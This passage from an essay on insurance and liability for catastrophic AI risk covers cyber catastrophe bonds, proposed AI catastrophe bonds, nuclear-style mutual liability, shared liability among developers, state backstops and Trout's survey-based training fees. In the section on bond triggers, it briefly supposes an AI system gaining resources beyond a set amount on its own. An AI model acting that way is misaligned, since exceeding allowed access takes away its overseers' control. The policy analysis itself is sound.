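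The market for cyber bonds is still tiny. About $1.235 billion was outstanding at the end of 2025, and Trout and colleagues estimate that bonds provide about 0.5% of cyber cover. By comparison, Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) counts more than $11.3 billion of new catastrophe bonds of all kinds in a single quarter. AM Best expects cyber bonds to grow only modestly for now because insurers can easily get ordinary reinsurance.

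Beazley returned to investors on November 23, 2026, seeking at least $200 million through a cyber catastrophe bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The sale came just after the autumn's surge in AI-assisted attacks. If investors demand a much higher multiple of expected loss than last time, they probably think the models don't yet reflect what attackers can do.

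### Bonds for AI catastrophes

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil proposed similar bonds for AI. A frontier developer would pay the coupon, and the collateral would cover damage from a catastrophe its models caused. Developers could sell the bonds voluntarily, or regulators could require them for a license.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%. That is five to seven times the expected loss, close to what Beazley pays. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even at that size, investors would lose no more in a $2 trillion catastrophe than in a $5 billion one, so the coupon, like the premium on a policy with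 a limit, would not reflect losses above that limit.

The 2% is an assumption, and a real coupon would not show whether it was right. Investors have accepted coupons of about three times the expected loss on property bonds and demanded about 11 times on early cyber bonds. At those multiples, a 12% coupon could imply an expected loss anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

Somebody would also have to estimate the risk from AI, as RMS did for Beazley's cyber risk. Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would combine the work of organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute into a safety score for each developer. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. Such an index could rank developers correctly without showing how likely any of them was to cause a catastrophe. And if a formula set the surcharge, the differences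 between developers' coupons would reflect their scores rather than investors' views of the risk. Separate bonds for each developer would be more informative, because investors who disagreed with the scores could offer to buy one developer's notes at a lower spread than another's.

The choice of trigger would also affect what the price meant. Cyber bonds have used several, including the insurer's own loss, the whole industry's loss and the length of a cloud outage, according to Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*. Reti and Weil consider three for AI:

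- **Damages that a court awards.** This ties payment closely to harm, but victims could wait years. The coupon would also depend on how likely they were to win.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Payment would be fast, and the price would be easier to interpret, but only as a price for that event. A biological attack that involved no such access would not count.
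- **Total AI losses across the industry.** Nobody would have to prove which developer was at fault, but the price would not distinguish between them.

They suggest that early bonds could combine these, for example by setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

Reti and Weil hope that investors in capital markets would form their own view of the risk. Investors can resell a bond at any time, so its price could respond within hours to news of a serious flaw, while an ordinary insurance premium stays fixed until renewal. But investors probably don't know much about the underlying danger that insurers don't. In the cyber market, insurers have been teaching investors about the risk. The people with the best information work for the developers, and would probably not be allowed to trade on it. Trout and colleagues point out that selling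 a bond still requires a costly assessment of the risk, so bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting.

Investors would also want a higher coupon for an AI bond than for a hurricane bond with the same expected loss. Hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, but an AI catastrophe could send technology shares down just as the bond's investors lost their collateral. Many investors are already heavily exposed to AI: Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but that protection has a cost too.

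They add that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but it could equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many AI stocks.

### How nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents

American nuclear operators cover one another in two ways. They own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges its members premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they must also all contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage to the public than private insurance covers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and the operators together owe up to about $13 billion more, or about $130 million for each of the country's around 100 reactors.

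Operators owe this second layer only after an accident, so nobody quotes a price for it in advance, but an operator can estimate its expected cost. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that uses up the whole layer. With 100 reactors, the chance of one somewhere is about 1% a year, so the owner of each reactor should expect to pay an average of $1.3 million a year. Only about $13,000 of that comes from the risk of an accident at its own reactor. The rule therefore gives an operator little extra reason to be careful at its own plant, but a strong interest in how others run theirs.

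No operator could inspect all the others by itself, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that NEIL requires its members to belong to the institute. It also describes a power company that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer. Premiums played no part in this; the institute knew that the plant was badly run and could make other people act on that knowledge.

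Trout and colleagues think a mutual of this kind is a promising way to insure frontier developers. Its premiums could reflect inside knowledge that a commercial insurer would struggle to get. But if it could demand money from members after an accident, as the operators' mutuals could in 1981, its premiums might reflect only part of the risk.

### Making AI developers cover their rivals

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. This resembles the nuclear industry's second layer, although Friedman's own model is the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's claims. A formula would set each company's share by its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

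Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion in damage beyond what they can pay. If the other four must split that excess equally, each owes $25 billion when a rival causes a catastrophe, which averages $100 million a year. A developer that halves its own risk saves nothing on the excess, because it would already be bankrupt, but it saves each rival an average of $12.5 million a year, or $50 million in all. The rivals would have good reason to press it to take more care, or even to help pay for the precautions.

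These stakes are much larger than a nuclear operator's, and five companies can watch one another more easily than the owners of 100 reactors can. But there are also fewer companies to share the bill. A catastrophe at one developer could cut the value of the others just when they owed the money, and the law would need to cover what happens if one of them also goes bankrupt.

Friedman's rule would produce a price only if developers bought insurance against their rivals' accidents or formed a mutual with premiums based on risk. The formula's inputs are mostly proxies for size, so a developer that became safer without becoming smaller would owe the same share. Friedman expects that developers might take one of these steps, and points out that many of the largest American law firms jointly own mutuals even though they compete for clients.

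Rival AI developers may or may not judge one another better than outsiders do. A developer's engineers know which safeguards tend to fail and which tests are easy to pass, because they face the same problems, so they could ask better questions than most insurers. But nuclear operators lose little by letting other operators inspect their plants, since the power companies have mostly served different areas. An AI developer that opened its training methods to a competitor could lose its main advantage, so it might show its rivals less than it would show an insurer bound to secrecy. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make safety agreements easier, but that can't make companies willing to share secrets.

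Rivals could also share the same mistakes. Trout (2024) argues that the developers who get furthest ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. A mutual run by five such companies might agree on a premium that was much too low. An independent assessor could help correct this, and could also stop members from exaggerating a competitor's risk to raise its costs. It may work best if rivals supply the technical questions and someone else sets the price.

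The obvious objection to shared liability is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if others will pay for the damage. Friedman replies that developers already have this problem, because the public bears any loss that a bankrupt company can't pay. His rule would move that loss to companies with the knowledge and motive to prevent it. In its strictest version, rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had spent everything it had. He also considers having rivals pay sooner, perhaps as a loan, so that a developer close to a safety breakthrough could survive. Earlier payment would weaken the developer's incentive to take care, though having to repay the money would restore some of it.

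### State cover with and without a price

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that Price-Anderson limits the industry's liability to the two layers, so no operator pays more in advance because an accident could cost $100 billion instead of $14 billion. The government backs the industry for losses above that limit. Other countries divide the risk similarly. Under the Paris Convention, the minimum layers are €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together (*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026).

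The American government has charged plant operators for its protection and, Trout and colleagues report, has made a modest profit. But the fees were a poor measure of risk. Trout (2024) reports in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so a careless operator paid as much as a careful one with a plant of the same size.

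After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program that reimburses insurers for part of their losses from a large terrorist attack. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this cover, so there is no price to study. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the program has never made a payment, so there are no claims to study either.

It may also fit cyber risk badly. Recamara (2026), in *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*, describes a Treasury scenario in which a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Virginia causes $14.6 billion in insured losses. About 88% of those losses would fall in a category of cover that the program was not designed to handle. Recamara also reports that in July 2026 the Treasury was reconsidering whether the program could adequately cover catastrophic state-backed cyberattacks.

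Congress has so far focused on extending the program. In June, the House passed an extension through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension in late September, but the two versions still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but described cyberattacks and nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). Those are also the attacks that people worried about AI catastrophes fear most.

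Britain's state-backed terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, charges insurers for cover and passes some of its risk to investors. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bond ILS Market Report Q1 2026* (2026) lists a $134.5 million terrorism bond that Pool Re sponsored in March 2026. A British backstop for cyber catastrophes could copy this design and so produce a market price for at least part of the risk. But Pool Re is a terrorism scheme, so accidents like the CrowdStrike outage and ordinary criminal attacks would fall outside its purpose.

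The main objection to state cover is that it makes companies less careful. If the government pays for everything above $500 million and charges nothing, an insurer has no reason to care whether a developer could cause $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program has had this effect. They reply that the government would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway, and can't credibly promise not to, so developers already have free cover without conditions. An explicit scheme would let the government demand fees and security measures in return.

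The reply justifies a state scheme that charges for risk, but not a free one. A scheme with fees would still need some way to estimate the risk, and the government may have information that insurers lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Private insurers could then charge more accurately for the layers of coverage below the government's.

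### Damages and fees for disasters that haven't happened

Weil proposes that courts charge developers for an extreme risk before the disaster occurs. When a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the developer created. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the punitive damages would be $100 million. Trout objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. He also expects juries' estimates to vary so much that developers might prefer to spend their money on better lawyers. Developers would learn the price only after a smaller accident, and those that never had one would not pay.

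Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the expected cost of a disaster and with no policy limit. In the earlier example, a developer that cut its yearly chance of causing $2 trillion in damage from 1% to 0.9% saved only $2 million on its premium. A fee based on the full harm would fall by $2 billion. Weil's punitive damages would also grow with the size of the possible catastrophe, but a developer would owe Trout's fee before any accident.

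The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

*score = ln (share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)*

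Suppose the question is whether a disaster's yearly probability exceeds 1%. Respondents predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. This scoring method lets a developer's staff report how worried they are without revealing the secrets that worry them.

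Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so Trout would ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, fine companies that coordinated their answers, and make sure most respondents were independent. He acknowledges the method needs more testing. If the fee depended only on computing power, two developers with equally large training runs would pay the same however careful each was, so the survey would have to ask about individual companies.

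The survey also rewards experts for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right. An expert who sincerely puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 earns the same reward whether the true figure is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. By contrast, an investor who underestimates the risk can lose the collateral, and an insurer can lose its capital.
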